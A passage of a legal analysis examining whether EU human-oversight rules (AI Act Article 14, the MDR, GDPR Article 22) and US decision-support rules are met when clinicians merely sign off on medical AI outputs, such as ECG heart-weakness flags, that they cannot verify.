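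AESIA nevertheless recommends a human in the loop for most high-risk uses and is wary of leaving a human on the loop, because harm to people may be hard to reverse. It applies this to the insulin pump, where a doctor must validate or adjust each dose. This is good advice for the pump, because the doctor has the blood values and a wrong dose can do harm before anyone has time to correct it. It doesn't suit the ECG flag, because the doctor can only reject flags at random. Patients would be at least as safe if the software booked a scan for everyone it flagged and a nurse monitored the bookings. AESIA accepts that people often cannot validate every action, though the reason it gives is the number of actions.

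Article 14 therefore does not require a provider or hospital to put a blind validator in front of each output, though they may have other reasons to do so, including other laws.

### Who owes which duty?

As the provider, Anumana would have most of the duties. It must make the system comply with Article 14 before selling it. Article 13 requires its instructions to state the system's accuracy, the circumstances that could reduce that accuracy, and the foreseeable uses that could endanger patients. The instructions must also describe the oversight measures and, when appropriate, state how well the system performs for particular groups of people. A blind validator needs these facts most because she has no other information to rely on.

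Article 9 also requires the provider, when it works to reduce the risks of using the system, to consider the knowledge, experience and training it can expect of the deployer and the context in which it intends people to use the system. Since Anumana also offers its software to practices without heart imaging, it could not design its oversight measures around a cardiologist with access to an echocardiography machine.

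The deployer's list of duties is shorter. The European Union's *Article 26 Obligations of deployers of high-risk AI systems* (2024) requires the practice to use the system according to its instructions and to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, "as well as the necessary support". Together with Article 13, the duty to follow the instructions gives the provider influence over what happens in the clinic. If the instructions require an echocardiogram for every flagged patient, a practice that doesn't arrange one is breaking the law. If they only call for doctors to apply their clinical judgement, as Anumana's American instructions do, the practice can comply without arranging any scans.

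What competence is "necessary" depends on the job. A general practitioner is already competent to catch mix-ups, poor recordings and use on the wrong patients. But no amount of training would make her competent to catch false flags, because nobody can do that from the tracing alone. "Support" might reasonably include quick access to a scan. The Act does not specify this, but it is hard to see what else would help her oversee the results themselves.

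Article 14 obliges the provider to enable the clinician to oversee the system, and Article 26 obliges the deployer to choose and support her. Neither article imposes a duty on her merely because someone has made her an overseer. If she misses a false flag, she has not broken the AI Act, though she may have breached professional rules or national law. Article 14 contains no rule that places final responsibility for a prediction or decision with the people who interact with the system, although AESIA's guide places it with them.

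A doctor who runs her own practice is an exception, because a deployer can be an individual. A general practitioner who buys the ECG software for her practice is both deployer and overseer, so she has to check whether she has the necessary support.

Article 4 deals with AI literacy, roughly the skills and knowledge people need to use AI in an informed way. Until 2026, providers and deployers had to take measures to ensure, as best they could, that their staff were sufficiently AI literate. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended this to a duty to "support the development" of AI literacy, and added that nobody has to guarantee a specific level in any individual. The stated reason was that a strict duty did not suit every kind of organisation and burdened small ones in particular.

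This changes little for the appointed overseer, because Article 26 still requires the deployer to choose someone with the necessary competence and training. It matters more for colleagues without that role, such as a locum who finds "Low LVEF Not Detected" in the notes a month later and assumes the patient's heart is healthy. The practice now has to support his training but need not ensure he understands that the result can be wrong. Better AI literacy would help him interpret the result, but it would not help him or the overseer check it.

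The amending law also allows the Commission to limit how Articles 9 to 15 apply to certain products where sector law, such as the rules on medical devices, protects people at least as well. This power does not cover Article 26, so hospitals would still have to appoint competent overseers even if the manufacturer's duties under Article 14 were reduced.

### Why compliance is hard to test

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) describes two ways an auditor could test whether oversight complies. One is a checklist, with which the auditor checks whether someone has made the overseer aware of automation bias, whether she has received adequate training and whether there is a stop button. The other is an experiment in which overseers work with the system for a set time while researchers record whether the overseers detect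 wrong outputs, intervene when they should and override accurately.

Langer and colleagues warn that an auditor using a checklist may assume that oversight works because all the procedures are in place. The general practitioner is a clear example, since she would pass the checklist but fail the experiment. They also warn that without concrete standards, virtually any arrangement could count as compliant, because a company can always argue afterwards that it chose the best one possible.

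Experiments take time and need people with expertise in psychology or human–computer interaction, and their results may not hold in another workplace. Nobody has settled how often to repeat them, for instance after a software update or a change of staff. Langer and colleagues suggest combining the methods by running an experiment when the checklist gives no clear answer.

Testing whether a blind validator can tell true flags from false ones may be easier than expected. Every general practitioner without a scan has the same problem, so the manufacturer could run one test for all of them, using flags from patients with known echocardiogram results. In a set of 200, about 61 flags would be true and 139 false. A doctor who rejected 30% of the false flags and 10% of the true ones would show some ability to tell them apart, because rejecting flags at random at the same overall rate would produce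 a gap that large in well under 1% of tests.

The same test would not work for "Low LVEF Not Detected" results. Only 1.6% of them were wrong in Anumana's study, so 200 results would contain about three errors. A fair test with 60 errors would need about 3,750 results. The manufacturer could add errors to make the test shorter, but doctors might then be more alert, or more suspicious, than they are at work.

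Bauer, who runs a compliance firm, goes further and argues that the capability Article 14 requires is invisible in the output, and that a regulator can verify it no better than a customer can. Regulators can see that someone appointed and trained an overseer, but he considers this poor evidence that she can do the job. He cites an experiment in which 40 clinicians looked for torn knee ligaments on scans, and automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors they made with AI. He proposes that the provider vouch for human oversight by promising to pay if it fails. With a blind validator, how often the provider has to pay would depend on the accuracy of the software, so the promise would be evidence of that accuracy rather than of the validator's ability.

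Legal scholars have also examined the Act's use of "automation bias", a term from psychology. Langer and colleagues cite *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, a 2025 paper by Johann Laux and Hannah Ruschemeier on the legal implications of trying to remove bias from human oversight. Article 14 requires the provider to enable overseers to "remain aware" of the tendency to over-rely on the software, but someone can be aware of a tendency and still have it. An auditor could test a doctor's awareness by asking her about it, but to test whether she over-relies on the software, he would need to know which outputs were wrong. The doctor would need to know this too in order to avoid over-relying on it.

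### Standards and guidelines

A finished standard could settle some of this. According to its *General FAQ*, the European Commission has asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write harmonised standards for several parts of the Act, including human oversight. A provider that follows such a standard can gain a "presumption of conformity", meaning that authorities start by assuming its system complies.

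The standard on oversight had reached the draft stage by the summer of 2026, but a draft gives no presumption of conformity. The German standards body published it in English on 7 August as part 3 of DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) and took comments until 7 October. In December 2025, AESIA had still expected oversight to share a standard with logging and transparency. According to its project page, the draft offers terminology, requirements and guidance for organisations in any sector that sell AI systems or put them into service. A general standard can require the provider to explain how overseers will detect errors, but it is unlikely to specify what should happen when a cardiologist would find nothing on the tracing either.

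The Commission's guidelines have so far dealt with which systems are high-risk. The law firm Arthur Cox reports that under the drafts of May 2026, human involvement does not affect that classification, because it does not change what the system is for. A manufacturer could not avoid the strict rules by having a doctor sign off on the software's output. Human oversight is one of the requirements a high-risk system must meet.

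The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) promise separate guidelines on the requirements for high-risk systems and the duties of providers and deployers. Those would be the natural place to clarify whether "interpret" includes "verify", but they would not be binding, because only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act with final authority.

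### Can a system with only a blind overseer comply?

The Act does not ban AI whose individual outputs nobody can check, or require anyone to check each one. A system like Anumana's can therefore comply. But if the only protection against a wrong output is the approval of someone who cannot recognise a wrong output, the better reading is that the system does not comply. On a narrow reading of paragraph 4, that person may have all five abilities, except for most of the monitoring. Paragraph 1 still requires that people can oversee the system effectively. Paragraph 2 ties oversight to reducing the risks that remain, and that person's approval does not reduce the largest of them.

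A defender of the manufacturer could reply that "effectively" should mean as effectively as the technology allows. The strongest support for this reading is that the Act plainly accepts imperfect systems and overseers. But the technology allows more oversight than a signature, because a practice can arrange scans, and a manufacturer can collect results from many practices and tell them when accuracy falls. The argument would only work for a system where such measures were also impossible.

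How much oversight is needed depends on what the practice does with the result. If every flagged patient soon has an echocardiogram, the general practitioner's oversight matches the risk, because she only has to look out for mix-ups and misuse. A result of "Low LVEF Not Detected" is more troublesome. If nobody would have scanned the patient anyway, a wrong result adds little risk beyond false reassurance. But if the patient is breathless, the practice might use the result to cancel a scan. If it did so for 1,000 such patients, about 16 with weak hearts would miss a scan, even if the group were no sicker than the patients in Anumana's study, and no overseer could notice. To comply, a practice should not let the result replace a scan.

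No scan can show that one woman's percentage was right, so the breast cancer score can comply only if overseeing the system as a whole counts as oversight under the Act. Article 14 could be read to allow this, since it refers to the people "to whom human oversight is assigned" and to monitoring the system's operation, without requiring those people to be the clinicians who see the patients. A screening programme could appoint a team to compare scores with later cancers. Among 1,000 women in the top tenth of scores, the team would expect about 87 cancers in five years if the predictions were accurate, and about 57 if they were as inflated as in the FDA's figures. The team would easily detect that difference, but only after five years. Until then, it would have to rely on the first cancers to appear and on data from other programmes.

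If a practice had none of these arrangements, the provider would be the first in breach, for selling a system to places where nobody could effectively oversee it. Whether the practice was also in breach would depend on the provider's instructions. If they required follow-up scans and the practice ignored them, it would breach Article 26. If they required only clinical judgement, the practice could say it had followed them, but it would still have to explain what support it gave the doctor it appointed.

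## What do the medical device rules require, and which law will govern?

Article 14 will not bind makers of medical devices until August 2028, but the MDR already does. Anumana would have to comply with the MDR, formally *Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2017), to sell its ECG software to a European practice today. No provision in it specifically requires a person to oversee a device. Shojaei, Yakar and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Act and the MDR post-market requirements for semiautonomous AI SaMD*, compared the two laws and found only one MDR provision that comes close to addressing human oversight. Section 17.1 of Annex I requires manufacturers to design software for repeatable and reliable performance, and to reduce the risks that would follow from a single fault. An override button might help reduce those risks. But a false flag from software that is working normally is not a fault, so the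 provision does little for a doctor who can't check the flag.

### What the MDR relies on instead

The MDR's main test is whether a device is safe and performs as claimed when people use it for its intended purpose. The manufacturer sets that purpose in its label, instructions, advertising and clinical evaluation. If it describes its software as an aid to a doctor's judgement, an assessor will evaluate the software's safety on the assumption that a doctor is exercising judgement. That assumption is reasonable for the polyp marker, but it fails for the ECG software wherever the doctor has no basis for judging the flag.

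Annex I limits how far a manufacturer can rely on such an assumption. The manufacturer must also estimate the risks of reasonably foreseeable misuse. To reduce use errors, it must consider its users' knowledge and training and where it intends them to work. As under the AI Act, Anumana could not design only for doctors with a scanner nearby. But it is doubtful that accepting a false flag is a use error if nobody could have recognised the flag as false.

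The intended purpose also determines the risk class. Under Rule 11 in Annex VIII, software that supplies information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment is normally in class IIa. It is in class IIb if those decisions could cause a serious deterioration in someone's health or a surgical intervention, and in class III if they could cause death or irreversible deterioration. The rule has no lower class for software whose output a clinician reviews. For class IIa and above, the manufacturer must involve a notified body, an independent organisation that assesses medical devices, before selling the product.

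Whether a notified body is involved also decides whether the AI Act treats the software as high-risk, according to the Medical Device Coordination Group's *MDCG 2025-6* (2025), guidance that national device experts and the EU's Artificial Intelligence Board endorsed jointly. Simple class I software and devices that a hospital makes for its own use therefore fall outside the high-risk rules for devices. A hospital that trained its own ECG model would normally have no duties under Article 14, even if its doctors could not check the model's output. It would still have to meet Annex I of the MDR, explain why no equivalent product on the market could meet its patients' needs, publish a declaration and review its experience with the model.

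The rules on information may be the most useful part of the MDR for a blind validator. A diagnostic device must be accurate enough for its purpose, and the manufacturer must state the limits of that accuracy. The instructions must list the remaining risks and "any requirements for special facilities", training or qualifications. If the ECG software is safe only where flagged patients can have an echocardiogram, the manufacturer must state that in the instructions. Article 7 also prohibits misleading users or patients about a device's safety and performance. A company would be taking a legal risk if it advertised that a doctor verifies every result when doctors cannot.

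Annex I comes closest to requiring verifiability in its rules for lay users. Where appropriate, a device for home use must let the patient verify that it will perform as intended at that moment, and must warn the patient if it has failed to produce a valid result. For example, a blood pressure monitor can give this warning by showing an error code when the cuff is loose. For professionals, the manufacturer only has to supply the information needed to check that the device is properly installed and ready to work. Neither rule would help the general practitioner judge a flag, because a device that is working properly can still be wrong about her patient.

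### Is a clinician's review more than a warning?

Section 4 of Annex I lists the ways in which a manufacturer must control risks, in order of priority.

| Order of priority | Possible measure for the ECG software |
|---|---|
| Safe design and manufacture | Train the model on a wider range of patients |
| Protective measures, including alarms | Return "Error" when the recording is too poor to analyse |
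| Safety information and, where appropriate, training | Instruct doctors to combine the result with their clinical judgement |

The manufacturer must reduce risks as far as possible without worsening the balance of benefit and risk. For example, it need not eliminate false flags if doing so would make the software miss most weak hearts.

The MDR does not specify where a clinician's review belongs in this order. An instruction to use clinical judgement is safety information, which has the lowest priority. A manufacturer could try to raise the review's priority by having the software withhold each result until a doctor signs, and calling that lock a protective measure. The Medical Device Coordination Group accepts that human oversight can be a way to manage risk, and repeats the order of priority without giving oversight a fixed place in it. In its example, a surgeon may be able to override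 a surgical robot to varying degrees, but the software should not allow her to intervene at a critical moment if that would endanger the patient. The manufacturer therefore has to assess overriding as a hazard, even though it can also protect the patient.

A locked screen protects a patient only if the person who unlocks it can recognise a wrong result. The screen gives that person the means to intervene, but not the time or the awareness of the situation, which a human in the loop also needs according to a handbook chapter from RAPS, an association for regulatory professionals.

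The MDR defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity, so a doctor's review controls a risk only if it lowers one or the other. Suppose practices use the ECG software on 10,000 patients like those in Anumana's study. It would miss about 122 weak hearts. If the manufacturer assumed in its risk file that doctors would catch half of these, it would record 61 misses. But doctors who cannot tell which results are wrong might send, say, 2% of the roughly 7,800 "not detected" patients for a scan anyway. Those scans, about 157 in all, would find two or three of the weak hearts. About 120 would still be missed, almost twice the number in the file.

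Review by a clinician who cannot check the output is therefore no stronger a safeguard than a warning, and it can be weaker. A warning that most flags are false may at least stop a doctor from starting treatment because of a flag.

However, the order of priority does not rank measures by how well they work. An instruction to scan every flagged patient is also only safety information, yet it would expose most of the false flags. A busy practice may ignore that instruction, but the manufacturer could build the same check into the design by having the software request the scan itself. This would protect patients better than a signature and come higher in the order.

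### Must a manufacturer test the device with its users?

The MDR has no general rule requiring manufacturers to test a device with the people who will use it. It does require a clinical evaluation, in which the manufacturer collects and assesses clinical data to verify that the device is safe, performs properly and benefits patients "when used as intended by the manufacturer". This phrase supports a strict reading, because if the intended use includes a doctor's review, a test of the software alone leaves out part of that use.

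Other definitions support a less demanding reading. Patient benefit may consist of outcomes "related to diagnosis", and a device's clinical performance may stem from its "diagnostic characteristics", so a manufacturer could argue that it only has to show accuracy. It may also use published studies of an equivalent device. Anumana's study for the FDA compared the software's results with echocardiograms already on record, so it measured the software without a reviewing doctor. The Italian trial of the polyp marker had to include doctors, because a doctor must move the camera towards the green square before a polyp can be found.

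The easier reading is probably enough for a manufacturer unless it counts the doctor's review as a protection. The Johner Institute, a German consultancy for device makers, says manufacturers must prove that their risk controls work, and that they usually do this for safety information with usability tests. A company that claimed in its risk file that doctors would catch half of the weak hearts its device missed would need evidence that they do.

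An ordinary usability test might not show whether the general practitioner can tell false flags from true ones. She could pass it by explaining that most flags are false and pressing the reject button when asked. A notified body should ask for a test of that ability or refuse to give the manufacturer credit for the review.

The AI Act would make this easier to demand. According to the Medical Device Coordination Group, the Act adds human oversight to what a manufacturer must validate. VDE, a German technical association that also tests and certifies products, describes oversight as an external risk control that the provider must implement and verify, with an assessment in the technical documentation. A notified body working from the MDR alone would have to derive the same demand from general rules on risk.

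### A prostate scan under both laws

Shojaei and colleagues applied the two laws to software that uses magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) scans of the prostate and facts about the patient to look for clinically significant cancer. If the software confidently rules out such cancer, its output is the final diagnosis and no radiologist reads the scan. It sends doubtful scans and likely cancers to a radiologist. Shojaei and colleagues classify the software as high-risk under the AI Act and class III under the MDR. They cite a study in which AI that filtered out straightforward cases reduced radiologists' workload by 12.5%.

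| Matter | MDR | AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Human oversight | No specific duty | The provider must make it possible, and the deployer must assign competent people |
| Serious incidents | The manufacturer reports within 2, 10 or 15 days, depending on severity | Similar deadlines |
| A rise in minor incidents | The manufacturer must report a significant increase | No dedicated duty |
| Automatic records of what the system did | Less explicit | Required, and kept for at least six months |

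The main difference is that the MDR places duties largely on manufacturers, while the AI Act also binds the hospital. According to the law firm Hogan Lovells' *EU AI Act and MDR regulate AI-enabled devices*, a "user" under the MDR is the professional or lay person who handles the device, while in a hospital the AI Act's "deployer" is the institution.

As designed, this system has no blind validator, because the radiologists who read the doubtful scans can see the prostate and nobody signs the confident all-clears. A hospital could create one by making a radiologist approve the all-clears in batches without time to open the images. Shojaei and colleagues point out that the AI Act's oversight requirement is ambiguous here, because it could mean verifying outputs or making sure the system works properly. They think expert review of every case would defeat the purpose of such a system, and that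 clinicians may not stay vigilant enough to be the main safeguard. They would match the amount of oversight to the system's autonomy, provided the hospital monitors the system and it has proved about as good as expert radiologists at ruling out cancer.

They suggest that radiologists read a random sample of the all-clears to monitor them. This is sensible, but a small sample provides little information. Suppose the software cleared 1,000 men in a year and was wrong about 20 of them. A radiologist who read 50 of those scans at random would have about a one in three chance of finding no cancers, even if they recognised every cancer in the sample. The hospital would also need the reports from urologists and pathologists that Shojaei and colleagues recommend collecting.

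The MDR's rules on surveillance after sale also depend on what clinicians can see. The manufacturer must keep collecting and reviewing experience with its device, and hospitals supply much of that experience. Shojaei and colleagues want each confirmation or override recorded as evidence. But a blind validator's confirmation, unlike that of a radiologist who has read the scan, is no evidence that the output was right. If general practitioners had approved all 3,040 or so flags in Anumana's study, the record would show perfect agreement even though about 70% of the flags were false. The manufacturer would learn more from a few hundred echocardiogram results than from all the approvals.

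It is also unclear when a wrong result must be reported. Shojaei and colleagues treat any missed or delayed diagnosis of significant cancer as an incident. The MDR defines an incident mainly as a malfunction, a deterioration in performance, an undesirable side-effect or a fault in the manufacturer's information. A manufacturer could argue that a miss within the error rate stated in the instructions is none of these. On that view, the manufacturer would have to act only if the number of misses rose.

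### How the two laws fit together until the reform

The European Commission published *MDCG 2025-6* on 19 June 2025. The guidance is not binding, but it sets out a workable way to apply the MDR and the AI Act together. Both laws apply to a high-risk AI device. The MDR determines the risk class and the assessment procedure, while the AI Act adds requirements for hazards specific to AI. The manufacturer can keep a single set of technical documents and add the AI Act's requirements to the quality and risk management it already does for the MDR.

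The guidance describes the AI Act's human oversight duty in some detail, but for the MDR it can cite only the general requirement to design devices for safe and effective use.

The amending regulation of July 2026 moved the AI Act's duties for AI in medical devices from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The European Union cited late standards and delays in setting up national authorities. Many products will be exempt for longer, because a company that lawfully sells even one unit of a model before the new date can keep selling that model without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed, so a public hospital may face a deadline that a private practice does not.

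This gives manufacturers a reason to sell early and change little, even though their software ought to improve. Anumana's American clearance allows the company to release better versions under an agreed plan. In the EU, a retrained model might count as a significant change and have to comply with Article 14, while an older, less accurate version could stay on sale without complying.

The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify which of the manufacturer's AI Act duties it will limit on the grounds that device law gives equivalent protection. It could make a good case for limiting the duties on risk management, but it would struggle to justify limiting Article 14, which has no counterpart in the MDR.

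### What would become of Article 14?

A larger change may supersede all this. The European Commission's *Proposal for a regulation to simplify rules* (2025, COM(2025) 1023), dated 16 December 2025, would amend four regulations, including the MDR and the AI Act (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026). Importantly for AI devices, it would move the MDR from Section A to Section B of the AI Act's annex of EU product laws, according to the law firm Osborne Clarke's *Digital Regulation*.

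For products under a Section A law, the AI Act's high-risk requirements apply in full alongside that law. For products under a Section B law, little of the AI Act applies directly beyond the rule that classifies systems as high-risk, a rule on testing in real conditions, and the Act's amending and final provisions. Under Section B, Article 14 would no longer bind Anumana, and Article 26 would no longer require a practice to appoint a competent overseer. However, Simmons & Simmons' *EC proposes changes to AI in vitro medical device regulation* notes that the Commission could make particular high-risk requirements apply to medical devices again through a separate legal act.

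The EU's treatment of machinery shows what such an act could do. The July 2026 amendment moved the EU's machinery law to Section B but obliged the Commission to add matching AI requirements to that law, to apply by 2 August 2028. These must reflect the part of the AI Act that contains Article 14, but they need not reflect Article 26. Even copying this approach exactly for medical devices would therefore leave hospitals without the duty to choose, train and support an overseer.

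Parliament's public health committee seems to have noticed this gap. Its rapporteur, Oliver Schenk, published a draft report with more than 130 amendments on 1 July 2026, according to Mondaq's *How Will The EU Parliament Shape The MDR/IVDR Revision?*. The committee adopted its position on 3 December by 28 votes to 3, with 6 abstentions. *PE sprijină stimularea inovării și dezvoltarea de noi dispozitive medicale*, from the Romanian news site Calea Europeană, reports that members support removing requirements that appear in both the AI Act and the MDR, and want the Commission to propose rules tailored to AI devices. They also want health institutions to have rules on documentation and on human oversight of high-risk devices.

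| | The law as amended in July 2026 | The Commission's proposal | The committee's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must the manufacturer make oversight possible? | Yes, from 2 August 2028 | Only if a later act requires it | Depends on the tailored rules |
| Must the practice appoint a competent overseer? | Yes, from 2 August 2028 | No | Probably, under rules for health institutions |
| Does the MDR's order of risk control apply? | Yes | Yes | Yes |

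If the committee means only requirements that appear in both laws, Article 14 should remain in some form, because the MDR has no equivalent. Much would depend on how the Commission wrote the tailored rules.

### The case for one law, and against it

The manufacturers' case is that two sets of rules take time and money without making devices safer. Hogan Lovells' *EU AI Act exemptions for medical devices* warns that dual compliance would be complex and would delay bringing products to market. According to Osborne Clarke, the Commission also wants a leaner and cheaper system. A shortage of qualified assessors could add to the delay. For 18 months, the July amendment lets notified bodies for devices assess AI under certain conditions without a separate designation under the AI Act, which suggests that legislators were worried about such a shortage.

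Some of the duplication is real, since both laws require risk management throughout a product's life, quality management, technical documentation and the reporting of serious incidents. But *MDCG 2025-6* already allows manufacturers to combine most of this work, and the recitals to the July 2026 amendment describe the AI Act as complementing product laws "without duplicating them". The argument from duplication is weakest for human oversight, because the MDR has no equivalent requirement.

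A better argument for the change is that device law can be specific. The AI Act's oversight rule has to be general because it covers recruitment software and border control as well as ECGs. Rules written for medical devices could require a manufacturer to name the test that confirms each output, or to show that clinicians catch errors before it counts their review as a protection. Such requirements would do more for the general practitioner's patients than a duty to make her aware of automation bias, but the move to Section B does not guarantee that anyone will write them.

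Without Article 14, the organisations that test devices would lose an explicit requirement to test against. An assessor who doubted that a doctor could oversee the ECG software could still object that the risk control was ineffective, but could no longer cite an article that requires effective oversight. The manufacturer could answer that it had never relied on the doctor. That would be a fair answer if it were true and the manufacturer could show that the software was safe without her. The assessor should then ask why the instructions tell her to approve each result.

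For patients, the strongest objection is that an AI device would keep the high-risk label but lose most of the duties that go with it. Patients would still have the MDR's protection against unsafe products but would lose the AI Act's requirements on the hospital, which matter because a manufacturer cannot know whether a particular practice has access to a scan or gives its doctors time to arrange one. The committee has asked for rules on health institutions, which would meet this objection if the final law included them. Its members also want patient organisations to have a structured role in the Medical Device Coordination Group's work, which would give them some influence over later guidance.

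Another part of the proposal, which is not specific to AI, could matter as much as the move to Section B. It would put some software in lower risk classes, according to Baker McKenzie (2025), and products that dropped far enough would no longer need a notified body. Such software would also stop being high-risk under the AI Act, even if the MDR stayed in Section A. No independent assessor would then examine a manufacturer's claim that clinicians review the output. The committee would also exempt some updates from a complete new assessment and might let manufacturers support their safety claims with published studies that have not yet been peer-reviewed, as Calea Europeană reports.

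The full Parliament expected to vote on the committee's position at its session of 14 to 17 December 2026. It could then begin negotiating with the Council, which represents the member states' governments. Until the two agree on a text, a manufacturer planning a new AI device for late 2028 has to prepare for Article 14.

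## How do data protection law and US and UK rules treat a reviewer who only signs?

A doctor's signature on an AI output also matters under data protection law. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. Article 22 does not apply if a doctor really makes the decision. Hospitals therefore have a reason to have a doctor approve each output, even though Article 14 of the AI Act does not require it.

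In guidelines revised in 2018, the EU's data protection authorities said that an organisation cannot avoid Article 22 by fabricating human involvement. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. The general practitioner who sees "Low LVEF Not Detected" has the authority, but she cannot judge the result from the tracing, and if the patient has no symptoms, she has few other data to consider.

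### When a score is already the decision

On 7 December 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in a case about SCHUFA, a German company that scores how likely people are to repay their debts (C-634/21). A lender had rejected a loan applicant after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. When the applicant asked how the score had been calculated, SCHUFA gave only a general outline, citing trade secrecy, and argued that its customers made the decisions.

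The Court of Justice held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that banks refused a consumer loan in almost all cases when the score was low. The Court of Justice was also concerned that, if only the bank was treated as making a decision, the applicant could not demand an explanation from SCHUFA and the bank would not have one to give. It treated Article 22 as a prohibition, so the article protects people even if they never object.

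The ruling would apply most directly to a company that analysed ECGs under its own responsibility and sent the results to general practitioners. If the practitioners nearly always followed a "not detected" result, that result could itself count as the decision. More often, a practice would run the software itself or pay a company to run it on its behalf. The practice would then be responsible for the whole process, and the question would be whether its doctor played a real part in the decision.

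There are two good objections to applying the ruling to medicine. The Court was dealing with contracts, and a referral for a scan is not a contract. Patients also decide for themselves whether to accept a scan or a drug, so the software's output may be only the start of a decision. The second objection is weaker for "Low LVEF Not Detected" than for "Low LVEF Detected", because a flagged patient can refuse the scan, while a patient who isn't flagged may never hear that one was possible. The authorities' guidelines list access to health services among the effects that can be significant enough for Article 22. Article 22 therefore probably applies if a practice cancels a breathless patient's echocardiogram because of the software.

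To decide whether a doctor "draws strongly" on an output, a court should ask what the doctor knew that was not available to the software, rather than rely only on how often the doctor agreed with it. Suppose an AI is wrong 5% of the time. A reviewer who overrides 60% of its wrong outputs and 2% of its right ones follows it in about 95% of cases. A blind validator who rejects one output in ten at random follows it in only 90%, so she looks more independent by that measure even though her overrides are guesses. If a high rate of agreement were enough to trigger Article 22, a hospital could avoid it by telling its doctors to disagree more often, which would harm patients.

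Software that issues results with no reviewer is an easier case. The prostate software in the comparison by Shojaei and colleagues gives some men an all-clear that no radiologist checks. Those results are solely automated, and they affect the men significantly if they end the search for cancer. They should still count as solely automated if a radiologist signs them in batches without opening the scans.

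### Consent, and the human who is supposed to help

Article 22 of the GDPR allows solely automated decisions in three situations: the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or the person explicitly consents. If the decision uses health data, a hospital also needs safeguards and either explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest. Hospitals commonly process patients' data under a separate GDPR provision for medical care, which does not depend on consent, but that provision is not enough to permit a solely automated decision.

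A practice could ask the patient to agree that the software alone will decide whether he gets a scan. His consent is valid only if he is free to refuse, so the practice needs another way to care for him if he does. Agreeing to an ECG, or to treatment in general, is not explicit consent to an automated decision.

A patient who consents keeps the right to obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. This safeguard assumes that a human can reconsider the case. A second general practitioner cannot do that from the same tracing, so for a "not detected" result the right is useful only if it leads to an echocardiogram. No such test exists for the five-year breast cancer score, so a doctor could only correct a mix-up or set the score aside.

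The public-interest route may suit screening programmes better. A parliament could authorise software to clear mammograms by itself, and set how accurate it must be and who checks for missed cancers. That would be more honest than having a clinician sign off on results they cannot check, because the people who accepted the risk would have had figures to judge it by.

The European Commission's November 2025 proposal to reword Article 22 keeps the phrase "based solely on automated processing", so the dispute over token reviewers would remain.

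### What a patient can have explained

When Article 22 covers a decision, the GDPR also entitles the person to meaningful information about the logic involved. The Court of Justice explained this requirement on 27 February 2025 in a case about the credit-rating company Dun & Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22). A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit check.

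The Court held that the company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to the customer's data, in a form the customer can understand. A complicated formula or a detailed list of every step is not enough. The company might show how far a change in the customer's personal data would have changed the result. If the company believes the information contains trade secrets, it must give that information to the authority or court, which then weighs the interests on both sides.

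An explanation of this kind works well for the older breast cancer calculators. A clinic could tell a woman that her calculated risk would have been 1.5% instead of 2.5% if her mother had not had the disease. If the clinic has recorded her mother's history wrongly, she can say so and get a new result. For the ECG software, the personal data are thousands of voltage readings. The practice might truthfully tell a patient that slightly different readings in one part of the tracing would have changed the result, but he could do nothing with that information. Such an explanation can help a patient challenge wrong data, but not find out whether the software reached the wrong result from correct data.

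If a court accepts a blind validator's signature as real human involvement, Article 22 no longer applies, and the patient loses the guaranteed right to this information even though the validator could not effectively review the output.

Article 86 of the AI Act avoids this problem because it covers decisions that people make based on an AI output. A person who is significantly affected by such a decision, and considers the effect adverse, is entitled to a clear explanation of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision. To answer honestly, the general practitioner's practice would have to say that the software produced the result and the doctor had no means of checking it.

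But Article 86 applies only to high-risk systems listed in Annex III of the Act, with some exceptions. Most AI medical devices are instead high-risk because they fall under the MDR and need a notified body, so Article 86 would normally not cover the ECG software or the breast cancer score. Annex III does list systems for triaging emergency patients, so a patient given low priority by such a system could ask for an explanation even if the system was also a medical device. It also lists systems that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential services, including health care. A woman might argue that this covers software that a public programme uses to decide who gets extra scans, but her argument would depend on the manufacturer's intended purpose for the software.

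### Independent review as an American dividing line

Under US law, whether software counts as a medical device depends partly on whether the professional can review its recommendations. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excluded some decision-support software from the legal definition of a device, as FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) describes the result, in which "non-device" software is exempt and the FDA regulates "device" software.

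Software must meet four criteria to be exempt. The first, which the training provider CITI Program calls the "bright line", rules out most software that analyses medical images or signals. The second and third require the software to work with medical information and to support a health professional's decisions on prevention, diagnosis or treatment. The fourth requires that the professional can "independently review the basis for such recommendations", according to the law firm Hooper Lundy, which quotes the statute. The developer must not intend the professional to rely primarily on the software when diagnosing or treating an individual patient.

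The polyp marker, the ECG software and the breast cancer score all fail the first criterion because they analyse video, a heart signal and an X-ray image. They are therefore devices whether or not a doctor can check their output. The fourth criterion matters for software that works from facts such as laboratory results, diagnoses and prescriptions.

Two programs might recommend a dose of the same drug. One shows the patient's kidney test and the published guideline that calls for a lower dose when kidney function is poor, so a doctor can check whether the recommendation follows from them. The other is a neural network that has learned doses from a million patient records and returns only "40 mg". The first program could be exempt, but the second is likely to be a device because the doctor has nothing to review except the number.

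This comes close to making verifiability a legal dividing line, though the statute refers to the basis of a recommendation, not its truth. With the guideline program, a doctor who checks the rule and the kidney test has largely checked the dose as well. But she can review the basis of the older breast cancer calculators without being able to verify their results, and she can confirm an ECG flag with an echocardiogram without learning its basis.

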